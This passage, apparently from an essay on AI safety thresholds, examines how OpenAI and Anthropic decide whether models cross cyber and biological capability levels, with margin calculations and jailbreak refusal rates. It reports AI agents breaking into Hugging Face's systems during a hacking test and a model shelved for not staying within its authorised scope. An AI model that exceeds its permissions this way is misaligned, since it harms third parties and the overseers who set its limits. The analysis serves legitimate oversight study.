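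*Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, objected that OpenAI's security standard was vague and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Both points are fair, because a company can be cautious in applying a label and still make the label's requirements easy to meet.

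OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary" tests, covering hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first to pass them all. OpenAI did not regard passing as sufficient evidence that a model was High, because the simulated network, for example, had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. But it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that it was.

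Using tests that are easier than the real threshold creates a safety buffer, although nobody knows its size. Requiring a model to pass all three tests before it counts as High reduces that buffer. If a truly High model had a 10 per cent chance of failing each test, independently, it would fail at least one 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough to qualify, but it scored 87 per cent on the benchmark that OpenAI associates with consistency, and its successor scored 90. The benchmark had 34 problems with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts and could easily be chance.

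According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'", although the company's system card called this uncertain. People who hear only the label may think it reflects a measured capability rather than a precaution. They might then conclude that the previous model was known to be safe, when it had only fallen short of the threshold on one of three tests.

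### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

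More evidence followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code inside a web browser. Astra solved many more of these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold.

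This is the clearest case of a precaution that later evidence supported. Deciding that these trials amounted to "many" systems still took judgement. Astra's success on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network gives some independent support.

If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days. Those controls had already failed with other models a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this, but they were not in place during the test. A margin on the decision to release a model does not prevent harm that happens while the developer is still testing it.

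OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that summer's delays to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra. The company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also began to monitor far more of its internal work, which added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

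Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The decision then depended on the safeguards, which can also fail. In OpenAI's tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made eight would get through about half the time. OpenAI also has other safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, and judged that together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gave no figure for how much risk would be too much.

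### When the next threshold matters

Once a model has passed one threshold, the developer has to rule out that it has passed the next. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its second. Being cautious about the first threshold does not make a judgement about the second more reliable.

Such evidence can be thin, as it was for Opus 4. Anthropic ruled out ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, partly because one expert found little cause for concern in two days of conversations. The model scored clearly low enough to rule out danger on four of six computational biology tests. Some of its high scores on the others were hard to interpret because it had looked up or remembered the answers. A creative biology test had no clear passing score. Anthropic was probably right that the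 model was far from ASL-4, but it had examined that question less thoroughly than the one about ASL-3.

A developer can also compare a new model with an earlier one instead of measuring how far it is from a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low risk from unintended behaviour. If that judgement was wrong, the error carries over to Opus 5. The inspector of the Dee Bridge likewise relied on similar bridges that were still standing.

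Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The concern was what the model did without permission, so only a margin on the results of those tests would have been relevant, not a buffer below a capability threshold.

### How much doubt is too much

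A "cannot rule it out" standard puts the burden of proof on the people who want weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's rule for Opus 4, they had to prove that the model was safe, and missing evidence counted against them. Before the launch of *Challenger*, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers found themselves having to prove that the seals would fail.

In principle this produces a calibrated margin, and the lognormal formula gives its size. A developer that tolerates a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, for example, divides the limit by e^(1.645 *s*) and clears only models that measure below the result. The planning trial implies a log-spread *s* of about 0.19 or 0.56, depending on what the plus or minus 13 points meant:

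| Tolerated chance of being wrong | Margin if *s* = 0.19 | Margin if *s* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 2.51 |
| 1% | 1.56 | 3.68 |

Opus 4 was below the limit of 2.8 by a factor of only 1.11, so it fails under every combination. Sonnet 4 was below it by a factor of 1.65, which is enough to pass with the smaller spread. With the larger spread, it passes only if Anthropic accepts a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

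Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what chance of error it accepts. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so each company must decide how much evidence is enough, and two developers with the same results could reach opposite decisions while both claiming to follow the same rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or a lower standard of proof, but an outsider could not tell which.

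A stated tolerance of 5 per cent would make the rule easier to audit, and the margin would continue to grow with uncertainty. The rule would still depend on the developer's estimate of *s*, so an overconfident developer would get too small a margin. Adding a minimum margin, perhaps 1.5, would reduce the effect of that overconfidence.

### The models that developers cleared

These decisions are poor evidence of how often developers miss a dangerous model, because most concern models that a developer flagged. Any model that crossed a threshold unnoticed would be among those that developers cleared. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2-Codex both came fairly close to a threshold and were released without the corresponding safeguards, and nobody seems to have published a later, better test of either.

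The developers also chose the tests, decided the passing scores and judged the results. Outside specialists such as Deloitte and SecureBio took part, but on terms the developers set. Ho and Berg observe that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. They also note that readers mostly have to take the results on trust.

OpenAI could rerun the three canary tests on GPT-5.2-Codex with the best tools available now. If the model passed all three, the company would know it had cleared a model that met OpenAI's own conditions for precaution, and the gap between the old and new scores would show how large a margin it had needed.
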